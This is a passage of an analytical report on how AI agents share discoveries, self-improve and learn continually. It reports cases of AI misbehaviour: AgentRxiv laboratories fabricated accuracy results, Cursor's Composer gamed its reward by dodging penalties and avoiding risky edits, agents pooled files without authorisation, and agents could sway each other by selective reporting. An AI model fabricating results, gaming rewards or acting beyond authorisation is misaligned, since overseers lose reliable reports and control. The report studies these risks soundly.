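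Debate did no better in *SLMJury* (2026), which used small models to judge whether answers were correct. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Every debating group did worse than its strongest member.

### Whether one agent could always replace a team

Yudkowsky has claimed that in the limit, several agents have no advantage over one. Anything a team does is a computation, and a single agent with the team's combined knowledge and computing power could carry out the same computation without spending time coordinating with other agents.

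Tran and Kiela give a version of this in information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team passes around after reading *C*. Because the team writes *M* using only *C*, the messages can't contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. An ideal single agent could also write the same messages to itself and then answer exactly as the team would, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher than the team's. A team can lose information, for example if a summary leaves out a crucial date.

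The proof assumes that the single agent uses everything in *C* perfectly. Real models miss details in long or noisy documents, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team that filters or checks the material may then do better. The proof also assumes that the team has no information beyond *C*. If a hospital's agent can read patient records and a drug company's agent can read trial data, their messages give each agent information it didn't have. The same is true when different models have different skills stored in their weights. A single agent could replace such a team only if it were given all the data and skills, which their owners may refuse to allow.

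Ten agents can also read ten reports at once, which would take one agent about ten times as long. Yudkowsky's claim could therefore be true of ideal agents but be of little use for predicting the next few years, when models have gaps, read imperfectly and belong to different companies.

Human groups are an imperfect guide to teams of models. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews older experiments in which groups mostly beat individuals. In a 1932 experiment, groups of four did much better than individuals on reasoning problems that anyone could solve, and on the hardest problems members tended to reject each other's wrong suggestions. In a 1952 experiment, groups of four did no better than pairs at a guessing game. Unlike a human group, a successful AI team may be temporary, because developers can try to distil or merge its members into one model.

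### How methods move from systems into models

Developers have repeatedly built single models that can do what previously took a system with several parts. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this as a cycle. Someone builds a system around a model, perhaps by adding extra instructions, a search tool or a second model. If the system performs better, a developer changes the model's architecture or training so that the model can do the same without the added parts. Other people then build new systems around the improved model.

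Their first example is the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol using two neural networks, one that proposed moves and one that estimated who was winning, and a program that searched possible continuations. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined both networks' jobs in a single network. After 72 hours of training on four of Google's AI chips, it beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none. AlphaGo had trained for months and used 48 chips. The single network was only one of the changes, since AlphaGo Zero also learned entirely by playing itself instead of starting with human games. It still relied on search.

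The second example has affected far more of the field. Users discovered that existing language models answered hard questions better if the prompt asked them to reason step by step. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do this by default, so users no longer needed the prompt. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had announced reasoning models of their own.

Some developers have also trained models for retrieval-augmented generation, in which one component finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Researchers at Ant Group combined the two jobs in a single model called OneGen, and Cohere trained its Command R models specifically to work with retrieved documents. Schiestle and Imbrie had no evidence that other developers had widely adopted OneGen.

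This route avoids some of the obstacles to moving skills directly, because a published method can spread even where weights and private data can't. Thousands of outside programmers can also contribute to the next generation of models without training one. A team like Land's produces reasoning, candidate answers and judgments that a developer could use as training data, if the model companies' terms allow it. The next model might then solve a problem in one attempt that used to take 29 attempts.

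Schiestle and Imbrie chose their examples to illustrate the pathway, so the examples don't show how often it works or how long it usually takes. The pathway also can't transfer some of a team's advantages. Training can teach a model to check its own work or consider several approaches, but it can't give the model access to a hospital's records or let it read ten reports at the same time.

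## AI agents that share discoveries while improving themselves

People wrote the scaffolds for the teams described so far. But a scaffold is ordinary code, and an agent that can repair other people's software can also edit its own scaffold. Since 2025, several research groups have built agents that do this repeatedly, and some let the agents read records of what other agents tried. Unlike a team with fixed members, such a group can accumulate improvements, so these experiments test fairly directly whether gains made separately add up.

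### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a practical AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats four steps:

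1. Pick a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. Show a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the log of a task the parent failed, and ask it for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

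weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 before it has any children and 0.125 after three. A childless agent that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047, so the search seldom returns to weak agents but never rules them out. This proved useful, because the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a child that scored worse than its parent.

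After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to view and replace selected lines of a file and to have a model choose the best of several attempts.

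Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The system keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

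When the original agent made every change, progress soon tapered off. This suggests that agents that were better at coding also made better changes to themselves, a small example of feedback. The full system averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance probably doesn't explain its lead on that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for SWE-bench, where one run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

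The scaffolds could also improve other models, though not reliably. The agents in the SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and moving the best scaffold to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised that model's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But a scaffold developed for o3-mini on Polyglot raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, possibly because it fixed problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't have.

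The main limitation for pooling is that the branches can't learn from each other. Every child has one parent, and o1 receives only that parent's log. If one branch develops a better editing tool and another finds a better way to run tests, no descendant gets both unless one branch reinvents the other's improvement. Later systems have changed different parts of the design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task.

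### Group-Evolving Agents

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, let branches share. They point out that AI agents aren't animals and have no need to inherit everything from a single line of ancestors. Their method works on a group of parents at a time:

1. Pick parents that perform well and differ from the other agents in the archive.
2. Pool the parents' records. Each parent contributes the changes made to its code so far, its attempt at one task it failed, the log of that attempt and the test result.
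3. Have o1 read the whole pool and write separate advice for each parent.
4. Have each parent turn its advice into new code, which produces one child per parent.
5. Test the children and add those that work to the archive.

To measure how different two agents are, the method compares the lists of tasks they solve:

distance = 1 − (tasks both solve) / √(tasks A solves × tasks B solves)

If each agent solves 30 tasks and 27 are the same, the distance is 0.1. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most like it, and the method picks the agents with the highest values of

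score = performance × √novelty

An agent that solves 60% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.1 scores 0.19. An agent that solves only 50% but has a novelty of 0.2 scores 0.22, so it is chosen first as a parent. This scoring favours parents with something different to contribute, which pooling discoveries requires.

Weng and colleagues compared this method with isolated branches modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. On SWE-bench Verified, they ran groups of two agents for 30 rounds and the isolated version for 60 rounds with one new agent per round, so each method produced 60 agents. On Polyglot, each produced 40. The two methods also cost about the same, roughly $13,000 each on SWE-bench.

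| | Isolated branches | Groups of two |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot, best agent | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Useful tool features in the best agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best agent | 9 | 17 |

The tool features are the most direct evidence that sharing helped. When branches were isolated, the best agent lacked four features, all of which other branches had discovered but never passed to its line. In the group version, five of the best agent's eight features came from different parents. The number of contributing agents is weaker evidence, since an agent that reads two parents' records will have more ancestors even if it learns nothing useful from the second.

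In another test, the researchers put a bug into an agent's code and paired it with a working agent from its original parent group. The pair repaired the bug in 1.4 rounds on average, while an isolated agent needed 5. The setting was very favourable to transfer, because the partner's records came from an agent without the bug.

### How much of the gain came from sharing

The rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified came partly from switching to a stronger model. Both methods used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two thirds of the run and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. On Polyglot, they switched halfway. The switch doesn't favour either method, but it makes the improvement since the start look larger. Changes to the scaffold also contributed to the rise, since the best scaffold beat the starting one with every GPT and Claude model that Weng and colleagues tried.

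The 14-point gap between the methods is also uncertain, because the two scores may come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 of the 60 tasks in the smaller test set, but no whole number of the 500 tasks in the full benchmark, while 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. The third-best agent from the group version allows a safer comparison, because its 63.3% matches 38 out of 60. If both agents were tested on the smaller set, it beat the best isolated agent by four tasks, so sharing still comes out ahead, but we can't tell by exactly how much. The Polyglot scores both fit a set of 60 tasks and differ by 12 tasks.

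Weng and colleagues report no repeated runs for these scores. The results of a search like this can depend on what the agents happen to try early on, so one run per method is weak evidence of the typical gap. The two methods may also differ in more than sharing. The group version has its own rule for picking parents, and o1 reads twice as many records before giving advice. A stricter test would keep the parents and the amount of text the same and vary only whether the extra records came from another branch.

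Weng and colleagues also compare their agents with scaffolds written by people. OpenHands scored 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified and Aider scored 52.0% on Polyglot, but both ran on GPT-5, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the scaffold from that of the model. OpenAI and Epoch AI have since judged SWE-bench Verified to be flawed. Because both self-improving methods were tested on the same benchmark, its flaws cast more doubt on how capable the agents are than on which method is better.

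### Sharing failures as well as successes

Bhutani, Gupta and two colleagues, all at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, ran some of the missing controls in *MetaShare* (2026). They argue that raw logs are poorly suited to sharing because the next model has to work out which change helped. MetaShare instead turns each tested change into a short lesson, such as "add retry logic for malformed JSON", with a score showing how much the result rose or fell.

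Before each round, the agent about to change its code receives up to five of the best successes and five of the worst failures from other branches. Three copies of the agent then propose changes independently. A simple program discards proposals that don't run or are too long, and picks one of the rest at random. Every ten rounds another language model, the auditor, reviews the changes from all branches and lists kinds of change that don't appear among them. It isn't told what task the agents are working on.

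The main comparison was with DGM-Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which agents can also rewrite the instructions for improving themselves. MetaShare had the higher median score in all five areas tested, for example 79% against 71% at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper. Its best agent also appeared 1.7 to 2.9 times earlier than DGM-Hyperagents' best agent. Since MetaShare's best agent scored higher, MetaShare probably matched DGM-Hyperagents' top score even sooner than that. But each MetaShare round involves three proposals, and its total token use ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 times that of DGM-Hyperagents. For three of the five areas, the DGM-Hyperagents scores come from an earlier paper rather than new runs.

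The controls are more informative about sharing. In all of these versions, three copies proposed changes in every round, and the figures are medians of five runs:

| Version | Paper review | Polyglot, same model throughout |
|---|---|---|
| No shared lessons | 72% | 28% |
| Shared lessons | 78% | 30% |
| Shared lessons and the auditor | 83% | 34% |

Shared lessons alone added six points on paper review and two on Polyglot, much less than the gaps in *Group-Evolving Agents*. The auditor added about as much on paper review and more on Polyglot. The auditor also depends on sharing, because it needs access to every branch to identify what is missing. Bhutani and colleagues chose the best agents using the same papers that the paper review figures come from, so all three of those figures are probably somewhat high.

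Sharing failures seems to help. In runs with one proposal per round, sharing failures as well as successes raised paper review accuracy from 69% to 73%. On Polyglot, where agents could also switch to a different model, the full system scored 45%. Its score fell to 38% when Bhutani and colleagues shuffled the failures, pairing each description with the score of another failed change. The agents still saw the same kind and amount of text, and every description still belonged to a change that hadn't helped. The drop therefore suggests agents benefit from knowing which ideas did the most damage.

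A group can also get stuck, as in one Polyglot run where no agent solved anything for 19 rounds. In the last ten of these rounds, agents from seven branches all tried versions of the same idea, a majority vote over several answers, even though they shared a list of failures. The auditor then suggested eight new directions, the first of which was to let the agent choose its model. Two of the three copies wrote code for this, and the score on the development tasks went from zero to 50%. Most of this jump came from replacing o3-mini with GPT-4o mini.

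Pooled lessons can also interfere with each other, even though the weights never change. In one test, Bhutani and colleagues had agents read companies' financial notes and rate 15 kinds of audit risk as high, medium or none. MetaShare's median accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for the rival. It was more accurate than the rival on signs of fraud (57% to 4%) but less accurate on exposure to losses (15% to 69%). Neither system was good at the task overall, since a program that always answered "none" would have been right 74% of the time. The labels come from confidential client work, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

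Bhutani and colleagues also ran MetaShare on Polyglot with the model that Weng and colleagues had used. MetaShare's median result was 55 of 60 tasks, compared with 53 for the single run of *Group-Evolving Agents*. Bhutani and colleagues call this result competitive rather than better, which seems right for a difference of two tasks.

### An archive of papers by agents, for agents

Agents can also share discoveries by writing them up. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) set up an online archive where AI "laboratories" post papers and search for each other's. Each laboratory is a team of agents that reads earlier work, plans and runs an experiment, and writes a report. Schmidgall and Moor asked the laboratories to find prompting methods that would help GPT-4o mini solve more problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions.

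A single laboratory wrote 40 papers, reading five of its own earlier papers and five by people before each one. The best method it found raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the laboratory could read only the papers by people, the best results levelled off at 73.4% to 73.8% after about ten papers. Because the comparison involves just one laboratory, it mainly shows that a researcher does better with access to its own past findings than without it. The laboratory also had fewer papers to read when it lacked that access.

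Schmidgall and Moor tested sharing between laboratories by running three at once and letting each read the others' papers immediately. The best method reached 79.8%, and the three laboratories' best results averaged 78.7%. Three other laboratories, which could read only their own papers, averaged 77.4%. The difference of about 1.3 points, or six or seven questions out of 500, is small enough to be chance, especially because the laboratories chose their best methods using the same 500 questions.

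Sharing did save time. The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If the count is seven papers each, the three had written about 21 together, so they did nearly as much work as the single laboratory in a third of the time. After 40 papers each, they had cost $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and they sometimes duplicated one another's experiments.

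The best method from the single laboratory also helped on other tests, raising GPT-4o mini's score on medical exam questions from 74.9% to 81.6%, for example. But Schmidgall and Moor describe their agents' better ideas as mostly variations on existing methods. The best method, which has the model reason along several paths and combine the results, is similar to ones people had already tried.

False results are a serious problem for an archive like this. Some programs generated realistic accuracy figures from random numbers, and some papers reported experiments that had never worked. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the scoring of drafts encouraged this, because papers with better results tended to score higher. They checked the code and output by hand before accepting any accuracy figure. Without such checks, an invented breakthrough could mislead every laboratory that reads about it, so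 how quickly laboratories can share discoveries may depend on how quickly the results can be verified.

### Automated researchers with a common forum

Anthropic has used a similar arrangement for safety research, with stricter checks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four agents first write a shared survey of earlier methods. Five others then spend up to 48 hours trying to correct the same kind of bad behaviour in a model. Each proposes a method, gets approval for its code and trains the model within a fixed computing budget. A separate evaluator scores the result on data the agents can't see and posts the score to a forum and leaderboard that all five can read. An agent therefore can't make up its own score, as some of the AgentRxiv laboratories did.

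Measuring how much the forum adds would require running the same five researchers without it. Five isolated researchers could still try a wider range of ideas than one, and reading each other's ideas might make their attempts too similar, as it did with Land's puzzle solvers. In an earlier experiment on training strong models with help from weaker ones, Wen and colleagues assigned each agent its own research direction, which is one way to keep the attempts different.

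*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) adapts that experiment to study how agents might manipulate each other. The agents can't talk directly, but one can sway another by choosing which results to publish or by making its own line of research sound more promising. A separate evaluator prevents false scores but not selective reporting. Agents may also share when nobody intended them to. METR, which tests AI agents, reported in August 2026 that agents in a test had pooled messages and files without authorisation.

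### What actually improves

These systems improve different things, and none of them improves the model that does the improving:

| System | What improves | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | The model and the search rules |
| Group-Evolving Agents | The scaffold, using records from other branches | The search rules, and the model apart from one planned upgrade |
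| MetaShare | The scaffold, and the advice that guides the search | The models' weights and the rules for sharing |
| AgentRxiv | A prompting method for another model | Both models' weights |
| Anthropic's automated researchers | The weights of a model under study | The researchers' own model |

A better scaffold lets a model use more of the ability it already has, so the gains should shrink as less of that ability is left unused. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits their system. The most useful inventions in these experiments were fairly ordinary, such as better editing tools and more careful testing. A scaffold that people had already refined for months might gain much less than the bare one each run started with.

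Better search is potentially more important, because it could help with any later problem. MetaShare's shared lessons and auditor help it find good agents in fewer rounds. But people wrote the rules for choosing lessons and calling the auditor, and the agents can't change them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for picking parent agents are fixed in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future agents rewrite their own training programs, so that they could update the model as well as its scaffold, the code around it. Testing changes to training would take far more computation. Their system could try a new scaffold on ten tasks and drop it if it failed, but an agent that changed how its model learns would have to train a model before it could test whether the change had helped.

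## One model learning from all its copies at work

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold still runs on frozen weights. Continual learning would remove that limit by letting a model learn from its work after release and retain what it learned. Patel's case for very fast progress combines continual learning with copying, so that what one copy learns at work reaches all the others.

### Patel's argument

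Patel set out the argument in June 2025 on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast, after spending more than a hundred hours building AI tools to help produce the show. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at simple language tasks, such as tidying up transcripts and choosing clips to post, and found no way to improve them through feedback. If he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs while working on an essay with it, its next suggestions were better, but the improvement did not last into the next session. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked.

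His argument has five steps:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. Current models can't do this, so they can't take over most whole jobs.
2. Developers will eventually find a way for models to learn on the job as people do.
3. Companies will put copies to work throughout the economy, and each copy will learn from its own job.
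4. Unlike people, the copies can merge what they learn, so one model in effect learns every job.
5. That model may quickly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, even if nobody improves the algorithms any further.

Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". The gains come from experience, whereas in the more familiar kind, AI systems write the code for better AI systems. No new algorithms are needed after step 2, but step 2 requires a method that nobody had in 2025. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

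His next essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes how the merging might work. The researcher Beren Millidge had suggested to him that specialised agents might do jobs and send what they learned back to a central model, which would absorb it in batches by distillation. Patel expected this ability to improve gradually, much like in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), which GPT-3 made famous and developers are still improving. He thought companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people might take another five to ten years. He therefore didn't expect the first company with a working version to get far ahead, because rivals would try the feature, work out how it was done and copy it.

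In August 2026, Patel put more weight on the leader's advantage. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model that its developer updates daily from millions of work sessions. The company with the best model would get more of the difficult work, and so more useful feedback, which would improve its model further. Companies would also feel pressure to release their best models sooner. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it, a delay that under continual learning would mean giving up four months of experience.

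The two essays are compatible if rivals can copy the method but not the experience. But Patel argued in December that earlier advantages of this sort, such as having more chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition. The leader would pull away only if continual learning made customer data far more valuable than it has been so far.

### What more copies add

A large number of copies helps most with things that a single copy would rarely see. Suppose that a copy has probability *p* of meeting a certain lesson in a month, and that *N* copies work independently. The probability that at least one of them meets it is

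1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p*, the chance that a given copy encounters the lesson in a month, is 1 in 1,000, a single copy would take 83 years on average to encounter it. With 1,000 copies, the chance that at least one encounters it within a month is 63%, and with 10,000 copies, at least one almost certainly will.

| Chance that one copy meets the lesson in a month | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
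|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | almost 100% |

Suppose there are 100 lessons of each kind. In a month, 1,000 copies would together encounter about 164 of the 300 lessons, and they would encounter each common lesson about 100 times. Another 9,000 copies would add only about 45 lessons, and it would take around a million copies to encounter nearly all of them. How much additional copies help therefore depends on how many rare lessons there are and how much they matter.

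Patel expects diminishing returns from adding copies. He thinks the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less, and he doubts the millionth would find anything very important that the others had missed. A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that this may be true of consulting but not of AI research or physical work, where unusual situations are so varied that even the billionth copy could find something important. Both could be right if the value of extra copies differs from job to job.

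The calculation also assumes that a lesson is useful outside the place where a copy learned it. Patel's December essay gives an example where it might not be. A biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looks like one, and the answer depends partly on how her laboratory prepares its slides. Patel used the example to argue that models need to learn at work because jobs are full of small, local skills. But the more local a skill is, the less another laboratory gains from a model that has it. If most learning on the job is this local, step 2 of his argument could be very valuable to employers while step 4 added little.

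Even when a copy encounters a lesson, the shared model may not learn it. If each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of encountering a particular lesson in a given month, 1,000 copies will encounter it about once a month. After a month, the developer would have about one example, and would have to tell it apart from a coincidence. Collecting ten examples would take about ten months, or 10,000 copies running for one month.

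### From one job to shared weights

Suppose that a copy handling customs forms for a freight company discovers that one port rejects a form unless it includes a certain code. To give this lesson to every copy, the developer has to:

1. record the work, including the rejection and the correction,
2. judge which action led to success,
3. remove private data, if the customer allows reuse at all,
4. train the shared model on the lesson,
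5. test the new version,
6. release it.

Recording is mostly easy for software, although a log that omits the port's reply won't show when the code is necessary. Judging success is harder because the port may clear the goods days later, after the agent has changed several things, and a customer who says nothing may be satisfied or may have fixed the form herself. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt named two weaknesses of current models in a reply to Patel's June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, reproduced with a copy of the essay. They are worse than people at reliably checking their own work, especially when training rewards them for passing the check, and they learn less from each example. Greenblatt considered these differences of degree and said that models and training methods were improving on both.

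Customers may refuse to let anyone train on their work. If 90% of them refuse, 10,000 copies contribute only as much as 1,000. For a lesson that each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of encountering in a month, the chance that at least one contributing copy encounters it that month drops from near certainty to 63%. The loss could be much larger, because refusals won't be random. If every hospital refuses, the model will miss the lessons that occur only in hospitals, however many copies work in other businesses.

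Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who allow training, especially on difficult and valuable work, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who don't. Customers might accept such terms for routine work but refuse them for work that gives them an advantage over competitors.

Even with permission, the developer has to separate useful lessons from confidential information. It can delete the freight company's name and keep the rule about the port, but some lessons are themselves confidential, such as that a certain supplier will accept a 30% discount. Rare lessons are especially hard to anonymise because few customers could have supplied them. Removing private data could therefore remove much of what the extra copies contribute. Editing the text also may not be enough, because training on filtered data can still pass traits between copies of the same model.

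Training then has to add the new lesson without damaging the rest of the model. Patel acknowledges that updating one customer's version is easier than combining many separately updated versions. Averaging their weights, for example, weakens a skill that only one version has.

Tests before release have to catch any damage, as well as deliberate sabotage. Patel warns that users could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in the model that everyone shares. A company that updates its model daily also can't spend weeks on each safety evaluation. The computer scientist Yejin Choi points out in *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that has kept learning. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead of a single check before release.

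The cost of computing affects whose lessons go into a shared model. A chip is most efficient when many people use the same weights at once, because it can process their requests together. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use the hardware well, and that the only user of a personal version might pay over 100 times as much for computing per request. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on methods for storing what a model learns in its weights, therefore predicts that early uses will involve updates shared by many customers. But a large company has enough traffic to run its own version, so some of the richest sources of experience could stay out of the shared model.

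A market for separate versions already exists. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, had raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. Its customers connect an open model to their own applications and collect data on how well it works, and the platform retrains it automatically. The legal AI company Harvey, for example, uses the platform to teach models the details of contract analysis. These models learn from deployment, but the process doesn't by itself pass one customer's lessons to another.

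### Retraining every few hours

According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), developers update deployed language models centrally every few weeks or months. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding program, has updated one of its models much more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company retrains this model, which suggests a programmer's next edit and lets the programmer accept it by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

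In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected reward is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training encourages the model to make suggestions that have at least that chance and otherwise to show nothing. Each training step changes the weights in the direction

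reward × ∇ log π(suggestion | code)

Here π is the probability the model gave to that suggestion, and ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that raises it fastest. A positive reward makes the suggestion more likely next time, and a negative reward makes it less likely. The calculation is accurate only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before collecting data for the next step. In September 2025, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

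Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. This helps programmers, but it isn't evidence that the model learned to write code it couldn't write before.

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain, each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs a set of tests for lost abilities. The company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, it measured these changes:

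| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't give the margin of error or the number of cycles. Still, they suggest that a company might gain only a little quality by pooling reactions from a very large number of users. Jackson and colleagues also say that the reward is noisy, so they need large batches to see any progress. This is a particular problem for rare lessons, because they make up very little of a batch.

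Composer also found ways to get a better reward without doing better work. Cursor initially discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make one on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because users complain when the work isn't done. That may be less true in jobs where customers can't judge the work for themselves.

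When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it credited a larger improvement to more conventional methods: more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. The model started from the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so Cursor also benefited from another company's work without exchanging user data.

Cursor's loop is the closest existing example of Patel's steps 3 and 4. Thousands of programmers teach one model, and all of them get the updated model within hours. But they all teach it the same job. Patel's argument depends on a model that can learn from both an accountant and a programmer and retain what it learned from each.

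### Learning without forgetting

Interference also happens over time, when training on something new overwrites something a model learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago. A model that learns daily would face this problem with each update. *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on learning from deployed agents, cites evidence that larger models forget more. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, as CLaaS does with past experience from deployment, or by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

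*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) studies what should be the easiest case, adding single facts one after another. A model can usually recite a new fact soon after training but has more trouble using it to answer a different question. With every training method in the study, varied examples of a fact did more than repetition to help models use it. So a developer teaching the rule about the port would do better to write many situations in which it applies than to repeat one log a hundred times. When models in the study no longer gave the right answer, their probabilities sometimes still showed traces of the fact, so forgetting may not always erase what a model learned.

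The most promising results of 2026 come from a Google design that sets aside part of the model for new knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes that a model alternate between two phases. While "awake", it works and stores new information in parts that change quickly. While "asleep", it takes no input and moves that information into longer-lasting weights. Google explained the second phase in October 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. The model activates small blocks of previously unused weights, distils the new information into them and clears the temporary store. It then generates practice examples that mix different subjects, filters them and trains on the ones that pass.

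In one test, the model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages in sequence. Ordinary fine-tuning made it lose the earlier languages, while the sleep method caused almost no drop in performance. Google also tested mathematical reasoning on an open model with 8 billion weights, about the size of the largest model in the same researchers' earlier work and far smaller than the leading commercial models. The model also learned from sequences that researchers had prepared. Nobody has reported a test in which a single model absorbs conflicting, partly wrong lessons from thousands of copies doing different jobs.

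Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the earlier Google work was not a breakthrough and probably just made models forget a little less. He thinks a model that learns as people do would also have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The published results don't reach that standard, though AI companies may have better unpublished methods.

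Models have also started to edit their own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a model with 27 billion weights that changed some of them and raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. This was the best of a handful of sessions, and several others ended with no edit. Each session started from the original weights, so gains didn't accumulate across sessions, as they would have to in continual learning.

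### Whether notes are enough

Many AI products already store lessons as text. A coding agent might load a short file of instructions at the start of each session and search longer documents when it needs them. Patel doubts that this can replace updating the model's weights. He imagines a music teacher who lets each student try the saxophone once, sends the student away at the first mistake and gives written notes to the next. He argues that no beginner will play well on the first attempt just from reading the notes, however good they become.

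Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He replied that an AI system can consult millions of words of notes, build its own tools and retry a task from the same starting point as often as necessary. With enough work, he thought, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. Patel's problem with his essays seemed easier to him, because a few paragraphs in Patel's style had already improved the model's suggestions, and Patel could save examples like these and load them every time. Mowshowitz thought existing methods could accomplish a lot when combined with small trained add-ons and occasional fine-tuning. He expected AI to learn on the job before Patel's date of 2032, and was inclined to bet on it.

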